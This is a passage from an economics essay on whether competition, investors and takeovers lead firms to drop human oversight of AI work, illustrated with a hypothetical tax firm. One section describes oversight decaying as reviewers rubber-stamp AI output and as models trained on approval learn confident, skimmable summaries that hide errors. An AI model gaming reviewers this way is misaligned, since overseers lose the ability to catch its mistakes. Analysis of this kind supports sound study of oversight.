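Compulsory insurance could make the unsupervised firm pay for its risk sooner. If the law required it to insure against the full $5 million loss, and the insurer knew the true risk, the premium would be at least $250,000 a year, or $125 a task. That would raise the firm's break-even price from 76 cents to about $126 a task, well above the overseen firm's $87.

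## Investors who act on expected profit

An investor can pay for a firm's growth before the firm has made a profit. Suppose the unsupervised tax firm is a year old and still losing money, but an investor who expects it to reach a 13 percent margin gives it $5 million to open offices in ten more towns. The overseen firm has a 10 percent margin but no investor, and stays the same size. Their accounts would show the less profitable firm growing faster, even though the investor funded all of that growth because of the profit it expected.

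A weak link between past profit and growth can therefore go with strong selection. If a firm's growth depends on the margin that investors expect it to earn, then

b = investors' slope × correlation between current and expected margins

provided that both kinds of margin vary equally between firms. The investors' slope is how much faster a firm grows for each extra point of expected margin. If it were 1.55 and the correlation were 0.2, b would be 0.31, the Italian median. But if investors correctly foresaw a lasting 24-point gap, unsupervised firms would go from 10 to 90 percent of the market in about 12 years instead of 60.

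This argument probably doesn't explain the low b among established manufacturers. Their margins change little from year to year, so this year's margin predicts next year's well. If investors in those industries put their money where they expected profit, b would be nearly as steep as the investors' slope. The argument is more convincing for young firms and new technologies, where current results predict later ones poorly.

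Kulveit and colleagues predict that investors will favor AI-driven firms, and they have in mind technology that a firm can copy for the cost of the computing. A human expert takes years to train. If checking each tax return took 109 minutes, the review time in GDPval, an overseen firm that prepared 50,000 returns a year would need about 50 accountants just to check them, at a cost of $4.3 million. GPT-5's drafts would cost $38,000. An investor who wants the firm to grow quickly may worry less about the $4.3 million than about the months it takes to find 50 good accountants.

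Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will take over the work, even if it can't yet. If fewer people train as accountants for that reason, those who remain will cost more to hire, and the belief that oversight is a bad investment will be partly self-fulfilling.

### What changes when firms can raise money

Blume and Easley's theorem that the more profitable firm wins assumes that firms have no outside funding. When Blume and Easley added a market for loans and for investment in firms, the outcome depended on investors' forecasts. If every investor forecasts prices and returns correctly, nobody invests in a less profitable firm, so it never operates. In such a market, a firm whose human oversight costs more than it returns would never open, rather than slowly losing share.

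If some investors are wrong, the market selects among investors, and a firm lasts as long as its backers have money. One of Blume and Easley's examples has two investors and three technologies. The third technology produces 20 percent less than the second from the same inputs. The first investor avoids the third technology but relies on forecasts that would be right only if everyone invested sensibly. The second investor always puts 87.5 percent of savings into the first technology and the rest into the third.

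Unless the first investor starts with more than 99.94 percent of the wealth, the second investor's share eventually stays between about 29 and 62 percent, even though we would expect that investor to go broke. The second investor therefore keeps funding the inferior technology forever. Whenever the first investor owns nearly all the wealth, too little money goes into the first technology, so its return rises. The second investor has a lot of money in that technology, so the second investor's share of the wealth grows.

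In another example, an investor whose forecasts are correct no matter what others do drives out the mistaken investor. Blume and Easley think no one can be expected to forecast that well, because it would require anticipating everyone else's mistakes. So a backer who overrates human oversight could keep an unprofitable firm with such oversight open indefinitely if the backer's other investments do well, and one who overrates unchecked AI could do the same for a reckless firm.

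A less profitable firm can also raise money when investors make no mistakes. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models an entrepreneur who raises money once, at the start, by offering investors a plan of payouts. Earnings then vary at random, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. Profit here is the expected value of all payouts, with later ones counting for less.

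Firms that maximize profit eventually go bankrupt because they keep too little in reserve. They pay out everything above a fixed ceiling, since a larger reserve would delay payouts for too little benefit. After enough time, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers, even if new ones keep entering the market.

A firm that pays out less than it earns on average has some chance of lasting forever. If its payouts and its average earnings are constant, then

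chance of never failing = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y ÷ s)

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is starting capital and s is the variance of yearly earnings. Oversight could affect both m and s. Suppose (the figures are invented) that both tax firms start with $1 million and pay their investors $200,000 a year. The unsupervised firm earns $300,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of $400,000. The overseen firm earns only $240,000, but its accountants catch the worst errors, so the standard deviation is $200,000. The unsupervised firm has a 71 percent chance of never failing, and the overseen firm has an 86 percent chance.

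Investors will fund a firm like this if it offers the market rate of return, even if it could offer more. Suppose the market requires payouts worth $1.10 today for each dollar invested, and a good firm could pay $1.30. The firm can pay the $1.10 and hold back up to 20 cents, which it could keep as a reserve or, by the same logic, spend on oversight. Unlike the firms in Blume and Easley's examples, it doesn't need investors to rescue it later.

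This freedom exists only because firms differ in how productive they can be. It would disappear if investors could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, since nobody would then accept less than the best return. AI may bring some industries closer to that point, if their best firms consist mostly of software. Any delay in copying still leaves some freedom, though less of it. A tax firm's clients and reputation, for example, take time to build.

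### Buying the firm

Dutta and Radner leave out takeovers but note that the threat of one could limit how much a firm holds back. An investor who thinks a firm wastes money on human oversight of its AI can buy the firm and dismiss the people who do the checking.

Suppose an accounting practice has revenue of $1 million, a 10 percent margin and an owner who wants to retire. Buyers pay eight times yearly profit for such practices, so this one is worth $800,000 to a buyer who would keep the accountants. If return preparation makes up 60 percent of its costs and AI drafts are so reliable that review prevents almost no losses, dropping review would raise the margin by about 14 points and yearly profit to $240,000. A buyer who planned to drop review could then pay up to $1.92 million.

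This doesn't depend on the profit–growth slope. The practice was profitable and might never have lost a client to a rival that uses AI without human oversight, and its market share needn't change on the day of the sale.

Investors have started buying accounting firms to equip them with AI. Reuters reported in 2025 that Crete Professionals Alliance, an American group of accounting firms backed by the investment firm Thrive Capital, planned to spend more than $500 million on acquisitions and give the firms it bought AI tools. A buyer could do this and still keep every reviewer. It might earn more by having the same accountants check three times as many returns than by filing returns without review and losing the clients who came for the accountants.

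### Whether money goes to the best prospects

Investors don't reliably send money to the industries they value most. *Why Does Equity Capital Flow out of High Tobin's Industries?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared American industries by Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts. A high q usually means investors expect the assets to earn a lot. An earlier version, *Why does capital no longer flow more to the industries* (Lee, Shin and Stulz, 2016), ranked industries each year by how much new money they raised from shares and long-term debt relative to their size.

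From 1971 to 1996, the median q was 1.30 in the most heavily funded fifth of industries and 1.11 in the least funded fifth, as one would expect if money goes to the industries with the best prospects. From then until 2014 the order reversed, with a median of 1.37 in the most funded fifth and 1.58 in the least funded.

The reversal came from firms that bought back their own shares. Without them, money still tended to go to industries with a high q. Lee and colleagues argue that a large firm's high q often reflects profits from a protected position rather than opportunities to expand, so the firm returns cash to its shareholders. A large firm with a wide margin and no human oversight of its AI might do the same. A small one with room to grow is more likely to attract new money, so it is a greater threat to competitors that keep oversight.

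Firms compete over oversight mostly within their own industry, where investors' record of allocating capital is worse. *Does the Stock Market Allocate Capital Efficiently?* (She and You, 2022) covers American listed companies from 1972 to 2018 and measures the money they raised by selling shares, minus what they paid out in dividends and buybacks. Each dollar that moved lowered total earnings in the following year by about 7 cents, compared with spreading the same money in proportion to companies' existing equity. About 5.6 cents of that loss came from choices between companies in the same industry.

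Companies with fast sales growth and high valuations attracted the most equity, though they tended to be less profitable later. Past profitability was a better guide to future profitability, but profitable companies received less equity, perhaps partly because they needed less. Even so, the finding weakens the idea that investors move money to whichever firm will earn more. A tax firm that skips human review of its AI might attract money because its sales are growing fast, whether or not skipping review turns out to be profitable.

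AI developers are a current example of firms whose growth investors pay for in advance. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is a margin of about minus 109 percent. With a slope of 0.31 between profit margin and growth, OpenAI should have grown 34 percentage points more slowly than a similar firm that broke even.

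Investors who fund such a company have to forecast its profits many years ahead, and even current revenue can be hard to measure. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) corrected that figure, which had counted sales through partners in full. A tax firm could hardly attract investment on this scale, since few investors expect one to take over a world market.

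### How share prices react

Share prices can respond to expected profit within days. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could help people do more efficiently. They used employees' public profiles to estimate how exposed each listed American company's workforce was to ChatGPT. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the most exposed fifth of companies gained almost 5 percent in value relative to the least exposed fifth.

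The pattern also held within industries and when technology companies were excluded. It was stronger where AI could do the core tasks of a job, which suggests investors expected companies to save on labor. Exposed companies later advertised fewer of the affected jobs and reported larger increases in profit, so investors seem to have been at least partly right.

A 5 percent rise in a company's market value does little for its growth, though. To raise $100 million, a company worth $1 billion has to give new shareholders 9.1 percent of the enlarged company before the rise and 8.7 percent after it. The exposure score also doesn't measure oversight. In 2022, a tax firm that planned to keep its accountants to check the AI's work would have had the same score as one that planned to dismiss them.

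Investors have reacted unevenly to more recent AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the shares most sensitive to AI earned higher returns, especially around major model releases, but that much of the gain built up gradually between releases. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), investors responded to DeepSeek's model only after the first analyses and adoption figures came out, but almost at once to Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Zhipu AI, an AI developer, lost 35 percent of its value after K3, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also own AI laboratories, had no significant losses.

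Investors also distinguished between business models in February 2026, when service vendors' shares fell on news about AI agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study, found the sharpest falls among vendors whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. A firm that keeps human oversight of AI and sells routine work by the hour could lose value in such an episode because investors expect the price of that work to fall, whatever they think of the firm's oversight.

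Share prices after announcements of job cuts bear more directly on the question, but the results are weak. According to e15's Czech business report *Velké firmy nahradily zaměstnance umělou inteligencí, investoři je za to potrestali*, the broadcaster CNBC looked at 23 large American companies that had linked layoffs to AI. Thirteen were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by 25 percent on average. These are raw price changes over different periods, not adjusted for movements in the wider market. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would have fallen about a third of the time.

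Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investment and job cuts by American public companies. Inc. Russia reports that the share price reaction was close to zero in more than half of cases. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign of hidden costs, such as employees who resist AI because they fear for their jobs. It could also mean that investors had expected the cuts, so share prices already reflected them.

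Layoffs don't show that a company has dropped oversight either, because the people who leave may never have checked an AI's output. Many companies that blame AI for job cuts have no system ready to do the work, according to Mondaq's *AI-Related Layoffs*, and some are cutting staff to pay for future AI projects.

### What investors can know about oversight

A company's accounts show its salary bill but usually not how many people check its AI, how long they take or whether they can stop anything. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm's accountants get forty seconds or an hour to check each tax return. Investors can still reward a higher margin without knowing where it came from, but then they are acting on past profit, not expected profit. To fund a firm that does without human checkers before the savings appear, they have to know about the plan and judge correctly how much it will save.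 A buyer who inspects a private firm's records can learn more than someone who buys a few shares.

Managers' own forecasts may not help investors much. Ma and colleagues found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Stan's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026) reports that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester expects half of those cuts to be reversed, often with cheaper or offshore staff. If employers misjudge the savings from their own cuts this often, outsiders probably do no better.

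Investors may also allow for lawsuits and accidents. Shen (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that uncertainty about AI rules raises the return investors require from exposed companies, while the opportunities AI creates lower it. A higher required return means a lower share price for the same expected profit. Suppose the two tax firms have equal sales, with steady margins of 10 percent at the overseen firm and 13 percent at the unsupervised one. If investors require 8 percent a year from the overseen firm, they would value the two equally only if they required 10.4 percent from the unsupervised one. That 2.4-point risk premium is large, but plausible if a single bad error could close the firm.

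Outside money can make oversight more worthwhile. In the earlier example, the reckless firm had only $500,000 to lose, so others bore most of the cost of a $5 million error. If investors add $10 million, the firm can pay for the whole error, and its average yearly cost from errors rises from $25,000 to $250,000, which is more than it saves by skipping review. The investors would then do better to insist on review by accountants, unless they can put each office in a separate company with little money of its own.

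### Evidence that would separate oversight from headcount

To find out whether investors penalize oversight, researchers would first have to measure it, for example by the share of AI output that people check, the time they spend and how often they stop something. They could then compare companies that cut oversight without cutting jobs with companies that reassign staff without cutting oversight. If one company moves 100 reviewers into sales and another moves 100 marketing staff into sales, headcount stays the same in both, but only the first has less oversight. Shares typically move by about 2 percent a day, or 3.5 percent over three days, so researchers would need about 50 announcements of each kind to detect an average effect of 1 percent, and more to compare the two kinds.

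The European Union's delay to its AI oversight duties could provide another test of whether investors regard required oversight as a burden. Lenders that use AI for credit decisions got 16 more months to comply, while the delay did not benefit firms outside the high-risk list. If investors do see oversight as a burden, lenders' shares should have risen relative to other firms' when the delay became likely, especially those of lenders that had done little to prepare. The delay also covered other duties, such as record-keeping, so researchers would need to know which lenders faced high review costs to isolate the effect of oversight.

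For private firms, the terms on which they raise money would be more useful. If the overseen tax firm has a 10 percent margin, its rival has 13 percent, and investors expect the same growth and risk from both, the overseen firm should be valued about 23 percent lower per dollar of sales because it earns less. Only a larger discount would suggest that investors penalize oversight beyond its net cost.

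## Firms that drop oversight before they are beaten

A weak link between profit and growth protects a firm's place in the market, but it doesn't stop the firm from dropping oversight before competition forces it to. The overseen tax firm could keep every client and still dismiss its accountants because a rival did so or because the owner expects rivals to.

Even if only a few firms drop oversight each year, they can shift more of the market than differential growth does. Suppose overseen firms hold half the market, unsupervised firms' profit rate is 5 points higher, and each extra point of profit goes with 0.31 points of extra growth. Differential growth moves about 0.4 points of market share a year to unsupervised firms. If one overseen firm in fifty, of average size, stops checking each year, that moves 1 point. If one in ten stops each year and none goes back, oversight falls from 90 to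 10 percent of the market in about 21 years. Differential growth alone would take about 280 years.

### How much change happens inside firms

Nobody has recorded how often firms drop oversight, but economists have measured something similar for productivity. Bottazzi and colleagues split each year's change in an industry's average productivity into within-firm change, reallocation between firms, and an interaction between the two:

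change in average = Σ(old share × change in productivity) + Σ(change in share × old productivity) + Σ(change in share × change in productivity)

where Σ means adding up over all firms. Suppose two firms each have half an industry. One produces $100,000 per employee and the other $80,000, so the average is $90,000. The next year, the better firm stays at $100,000 and grows to 52 percent of the industry, while the other improves to $84,000. The average rises by $2,320. Within-firm change contributes $2,000 of this and reallocation $400. The interaction subtracts $80, because the firm that improved also lost share.

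Bottazzi and colleagues calculated these contributions as percentages of the total change in each industry and year, then averaged them. They did this twice, measuring a firm's share of its industry once by sales and once by employment.

| | Within firms | Between firms | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, by sales | 153% | −30% | −23% |
| France, by sales | 89% | 12% | −1% |
| Italy, by employment | 104% | 41% | −45% |
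| France, by employment | 121% | 63% | −85% |

Within-firm change is the largest contribution in every row. Measured by sales, reallocation in Italy reduced productivity growth, because market share tended to move toward less productive firms. But the percentages can be unreliable because they are averages of yearly figures, which can be enormous in years when the total change in an industry's productivity, the divisor, is close to zero.

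The choice of weights also matters a lot. When firms are weighted by employment, reallocation looks substantial, but the interaction term cancels much or all of it. One likely reason is that a firm that cuts staff raises its output per employee and reduces its share of employment. A tax firm that dismissed its accountants would appear to shrink by this measure even if it kept every client.

In their 2015 study of four countries, Dosi and colleagues used employment shares and split the interaction equally between within-firm change and reallocation. In the median industry, reallocation accounted for 10 percent of productivity change in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and minus 1 percent in Germany. Within-firm change accounted for the rest. Individual industries varied widely. In textiles, reallocation contributed 57 percent in France, but its contribution was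 negative in the other three countries.

Neither study could measure the effect of firms entering or leaving the market, which mattered a great deal in American steel. But steel plants couldn't switch from one method to the other, whereas a tax firm can stop reading drafts at any time. Most firms also want higher productivity and have to learn how to achieve it. Dropping oversight takes no learning, so change within firms could be even faster.

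### Change out of fear

London's futures exchange, LIFFE, went through both kinds of change. In the mid-1990s it handled most trading in futures on German government bonds, on a floor where traders shouted and signaled their orders. A rival exchange in Frankfurt traded the same futures more cheaply by computer. LIFFE still had roughly two-thirds of the trading in early 1997, but it lost its lead around the start of 1998 and had almost none of the trading by the end of that year.

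LIFFE then moved its other contracts onto its own electronic system and closed the last of its trading floor in 2000. It remained a major exchange, especially for futures on short-term interest rates, so a researcher who counted closures would record it as a survivor even though the floor was gone. Floor traders were not overseers, and futures trading shifts unusually fast because traders want to be where other traders are, whereas clients of a tax firm gain little from using the same firm as everyone else. Still, LIFFE changed how it traded its other contracts without waiting to lose them.

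A firm may drop human oversight before it loses to a competitor even once. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. Dorsey said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The job cuts did not necessarily reduce oversight, but a manager who believes such a forecast has a reason to act before competitors do.

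The AI developer Anthropic explicitly made this kind of argument when it changed its safety policy the same month. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the earlier policy, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A promise to pause is different from checking an AI's daily work, but both concern the same authority to stop.

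Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

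In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that perhaps no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It had managed the previous level of safeguards by itself, "at reasonable costs."

Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe concerns the effects of a pause, not profit. Even so, the company gave up the promise before keeping it had required a pause, so no one could have predicted the change from records of firms' growth or closures.

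Anthropic still kept its existing safeguards, promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, and made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

### When dropping oversight pays whatever rivals do

Conditional commitments help only if each firm prefers to keep oversight when the others do. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a harder case, in which each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals choose.

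Each firm in the model decides how many workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm money, but the worker then has less to spend, which lowers sales for the whole industry. In an invented example, automating a task saves a firm $40 and costs the industry $50 in sales, a loss shared equally by ten firms. A firm that automates alone saves $40 and loses $5, so it is $35 better off. If all ten automate, each saves $40 and loses $50, so each is $10 worse off than if none had. A firm that held back while the other nine automated would lose $45, so automating leaves a firm $35 better off whether or not the others do it.

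Firms can't solve this problem by talking to each other, because each would still automate even if it knew its rivals would hold back. In a fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms may automate only some tasks. With one set of plausible figures and many competitors, they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the six policies they compare, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem.

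This result does not depend on market selection. In the basic model, every firm always has an equal share of sales, and no firm enters or closes. Firms would automate too much even if the profit–growth slope were zero.

The argument about lost worker spending doesn't apply well to oversight, since a tax firm's clients don't depend on what its accountants buy. Trust that firms share is a closer parallel. Suppose each unread draft saves a firm $86 but causes errors that put clients off AI-prepared returns, costing the town's ten tax firms $200, split equally. If only one firm stops checking, it bears $20 of that loss and gains $66 a draft. If all ten stop, each also bears its share of the losses the others cause and ends up $114 a draft worse off.

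The same reasoning can lead a firm to keep oversight. If an unread draft costs the firm itself more than $86 on average, checking is its best choice whatever its rivals do. A penalty that makes the responsible firm bear the whole $200 would have this effect, much like the automation tax.

The model also assumes that owners want as much profit as possible. Such owners would drop oversight whenever it had a positive net cost, even if their firm had no competitors. Owners willing to accept less profit would drop it only if competition forced them to, which happens slowly when the link between profit and growth is weak.

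### Oversight that remains on paper

A firm can also lose its oversight without anyone deciding to drop it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities it requires. People who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at recognizing mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

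Mitchell and colleagues add that the AI may change in response. Developers often train systems on people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This makes the next reviewer's job harder.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI without writing any. It also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when an automated aid was wrong, even though they had the information to catch the problem.

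This decay could make oversight unprofitable for the tax firm. In the earlier example, its accountants cost $500,000 a year and prevented $600,000 in losses. If they came to catch only half as many errors by value, they would prevent $300,000, and the firm would lose $200,000 a year on oversight. An owner who noticed might reasonably dismiss them. Otherwise, the firm would keep paying the full cost for half the protection, and it would still appear in a survey as having human oversight.

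It is unclear how fast this happens in ordinary firms. Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research about automation, early studies of generative AI and workers' own accounts, none of which gives a yearly rate of decline. They also consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an AI agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that AI is changing too quickly for people to catch up.

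They think firms can slow the decay. Reviewers could write down their own judgment before seeing the AI's, regularly do the work without AI, and rotate between tasks. Firms could plant known errors, watch for reviewers who spend less time on each item but approve just as many, and keep people from reviewing work they would profit from approving. Most of these measures take money or time, so they make real oversight more expensive relative to oversight that exists only on paper. Managers could also use the monitoring data to push reviewers to work faster.

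### Firms that put people back

A firm can also restore its own oversight. After quality problems, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, including former employees, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). The engineers run compulsory weekly design reviews, look for faults before a design reaches the factory, and reprogram AI tools that perform badly. A Ford vice president had said the company's automated tools lacked the training and expertise of its experienced engineers, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*.

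Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of new-car quality. The engineers' checks on AI may not explain all of the improvement, because Ford also expanded its AI inspection system and the engineers check people's designs too. Recalls, which were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, gave it a strong reason to act.

Reports conflict on how Amazon responded to several outages of its shopping site in March 2026. According to Roytburg, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems in an internal note. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an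 outdated internal page, and that it has since updated its guidance.

Other companies have rehired people without clearly restoring oversight. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* describes customer service reversals at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the payments firm Klarna. The people who returned may answer customers themselves without ever checking the AI's answers.

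Ford's failures were frequent, visible and expensive to Ford, so checking probably paid for itself. Firms whose errors are rare, or harm others rather than the firm, have much less reason to bring their checkers back.

### Room to choose

When profit only weakly affects growth, owners can keep oversight for reasons other than profit. The overseen tax firm, with revenue of $10 million and a margin of 10 percent, makes $1 million a year, which is $300,000 less than its rival. With a slope of 0.31, it would on average be about 9 percent smaller relative to its rival after ten years. An owner who cares about filing correct returns could easily accept that.

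It is harder to say how many owners have this freedom. Dosi and colleagues attribute the differences in growth that productivity doesn't explain partly to firms' "strategic freedom" and partly to researchers' ignorance of the causes. The data can't separate the two, so a weak link between productivity and growth doesn't measure how free managers are. A hired manager whose bonus depends on margins may have much less freedom than an owner, and investors can restrict it further.

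Other people can push the firm toward oversight. Accountants can refuse to sign returns they haven't read, and clients can ask who checked their return. The European Union's data protection law already restricts decisions made by machines alone when they significantly affect a person. Regulators say that a token review is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine. Where selection is weak, keeping oversight doesn't threaten the firm with bankruptcy, so it is enough to persuade the owner to accept a somewhat lower profit.

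A weak link between profit and growth may not protect oversight if owners expect other firms to drop it. Suppose each of ten owners would keep the accountants who check the AI's work as long as at least half of the others did. All ten firms keep oversight if their owners expect the others to, but all ten may drop it within a season if a forecast convinces them that the others are about to stop, even though the cost of checking and the link between profit and growth haven't changed. Warnings that careful firms are doomed could have this effect even when the people giving them want more oversight.

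These owners would benefit from talking to each other, unlike the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Members of a local association could agree to keep their accountants and let an auditor confirm it, so that no owner had to guess whether the others had kept theirs.

Firms' beliefs about their rivals may therefore remove more oversight than market selection does, at least while the net cost of oversight is a few percent of revenue. This inference rests on a handful of cases and on how slowly market shares move. Researchers could test it by asking firms that stopped checking their AI whether they had first lost clients to rivals that didn't check theirs. If most had not, researchers could ask whether the owners had expected to lose clients or had just wanted the extra profit. Better information about rivals might change the minds of owners who expected to lose clients, but probably not of those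 who wanted the profit.

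## Whether AI would let profitable firms grow faster

The measured links between profit and growth come from firms that expanded mainly by hiring and training people. A tax firm with a spare $1 million has to find accountants willing to move, wait for them to leave their old jobs, and train them. If AI did most of the work, the firm could buy computing power and add capacity the same day, so extra profit might produce much more growth than it used to.

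### Firms that can copy themselves

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined companies in which AI can do almost anything a person can and holds every job, including management. Such a company could run thousands of copies of its best engineer, which no company can do today, and spread the cost of training over all of them. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Computing power would replace talent as the main limit on growth. Patel was only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

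The essay claims that profit would buy capacity almost at once, which could raise b. It also claims that firms could copy successful practices exactly, which would improve inheritance, meaning how closely a new branch or company resembles the one it came from.

If money is the only thing that limits a firm's growth, then

b = share of profit reinvested ÷ outlay needed for each dollar of new yearly revenue

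As an invented example, suppose a firm reinvests half its profit and spends $1.60 to gain a dollar of yearly revenue. Its slope, b, is then about 0.31, the Italian median. If it reinvested all its profit and needed to spend only 20 cents, b would be 5. With a profit gap of 3 percentage points, unsupervised firms would then grow from 10 to 90 percent of the market in about 29 years, compared with about 470 years at a slope of 0.31. With a 24-point gap and a slope of 5, they would take less than four years.

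But very cheap capacity can also make growth depend less on profit. At GPT-5's price on GDPval, 10,000 extra drafts cost $7,600, which the overseen tax firm earns in about three days. Once both firms can afford every draft their clients will buy, another dollar of profit adds nothing to growth, and b falls toward zero. AI should therefore raise b most where firms can buy capacity quickly but that capacity is expensive, as with the long tasks that cost about $50 each to run.

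Patel draws on Gwern Branwen to explain why today's companies don't copy themselves. Branwen wrote that corporations consist of people, "not interchangeable, easily copied widgets or strands of DNA." But an automated firm could open a hundredth branch identical to its first, and improvements could then accumulate through selection. Yudkowsky thought companies copy themselves too poorly for this to happen.

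A firm can drop oversight in a single step, without any such copying, but better copying would still help the unsupervised tax firm more than the overseen one. The unsupervised firm could copy everything it does, while the overseen firm could copy its rule that an accountant must approve every return but could not copy the accountant who does the approving.

Patel expects profit and loss to remain the test of whether an automated firm works, since a company that relies only on internal planning can lose touch with its market. Patel also warns that AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know "roughly nothing," so people could lose oversight of the whole firm as well as its individual products.

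### Reviewers as a limit on growth

Because people are slow to recruit, oversight can hold a firm back even if it costs nothing. If accountants check every return,

returns per year ≤ number of accountants × returns each can check

At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, one accountant can check about 1,000 returns a year, so a firm with ten accountants can file at most about 10,000. Suppose overseen firms are at this limit and can hire and train enough accountants to grow by 20 percent a year, while unsupervised firms grow by 50 percent. If each type starts with half the market, overseen firms will have about 10 percent after ten years.

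This calculation doesn't depend on profit. Even if oversight prevents more losses than it costs, so that the overseen firms have higher margins, they could still lose market share. This is an exception to the rule that competition works against oversight only when oversight costs more than it saves, unless we count the lost profit on clients the firm turns away as part of the cost.

Firms may be able to grow a lot before they reach that limit, though. Checking a good draft takes about a quarter as long as doing the task, so a firm whose accountants stopped preparing returns and only checked them could nearly quadruple its output before it had to hire anyone. After that, it could hire accountants laid off by firms that don't use human oversight.

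A firm that can't find enough reviewers may decide to check less. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of work that still gets checked:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × (reviewers' capacity ÷ capacity needed to check everything)

Here m is the share of checking that software can do mechanically, such as arithmetic, and the checked share can't exceed 1. Suppose m is 0.2 and the firm with ten accountants takes on 20,000 returns. The checked share is 0.6, with 0.2 from software and 0.4 from people. At 40,000 returns, the checked share falls to 0.4, with 0.2 from each. The firm has kept all its accountants, but most returns now go out without a person reading them.

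Reviews can also become less thorough even when there are as many per paper as before. Gan found that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But reviews had become shorter since 2022, and reviewers had become less confident. The conference found more reviewers, but the quality of reviews appears to have fallen. The figures don't show that AI was the cause.

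In Gan's model, when firms hire fewer juniors, the number of senior people who can judge work falls only after a long delay, so firms might not notice the shortage until it was too late to fix quickly. Gan has not tested this prediction. If it is right, firms that keep human oversight would find it hardest to expand just when a wave of AI failures sent clients back to them.

### Other limits on growth

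Computing power may be scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows how people could keep some work indefinitely if the supply of computing is finite, because automating everything would cost too much. People could also keep some work if machines can't do some essential physical task. Scarce computing would slow growth overall, but it could raise b, since firms with more money would outbid the rest for it.

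Demand limits how fast firms can grow, whether or not they keep human oversight of AI. If the people in a town need 10,000 tax returns, they won't buy 100,000 just because a firm can draft that many. Two firms there can't both keep growing by half every year, so rapid expansion would soon push down prices, perhaps below the costs of the firm that keeps human oversight.

Some customers also want a person involved. In a survey of small American businesses (PYMNTS, *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*), 23 percent said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and another 14 percent said customers paid them to fix AI output. These customers could keep firms with human oversight growing, though wanting a person to do the work isn't quite the same as wanting one to check AI's work.

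A firm's rivals and clients can buy the same AI. Frequent AI users in the PYMNTS survey estimated that AI saved them the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue in outside help, but that they lost 7 percent because their own customers used AI instead of them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a McKinsey survey, found that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves. A tax firm that only runs returns through a widely available model, without human oversight, may soon have few clients to win.

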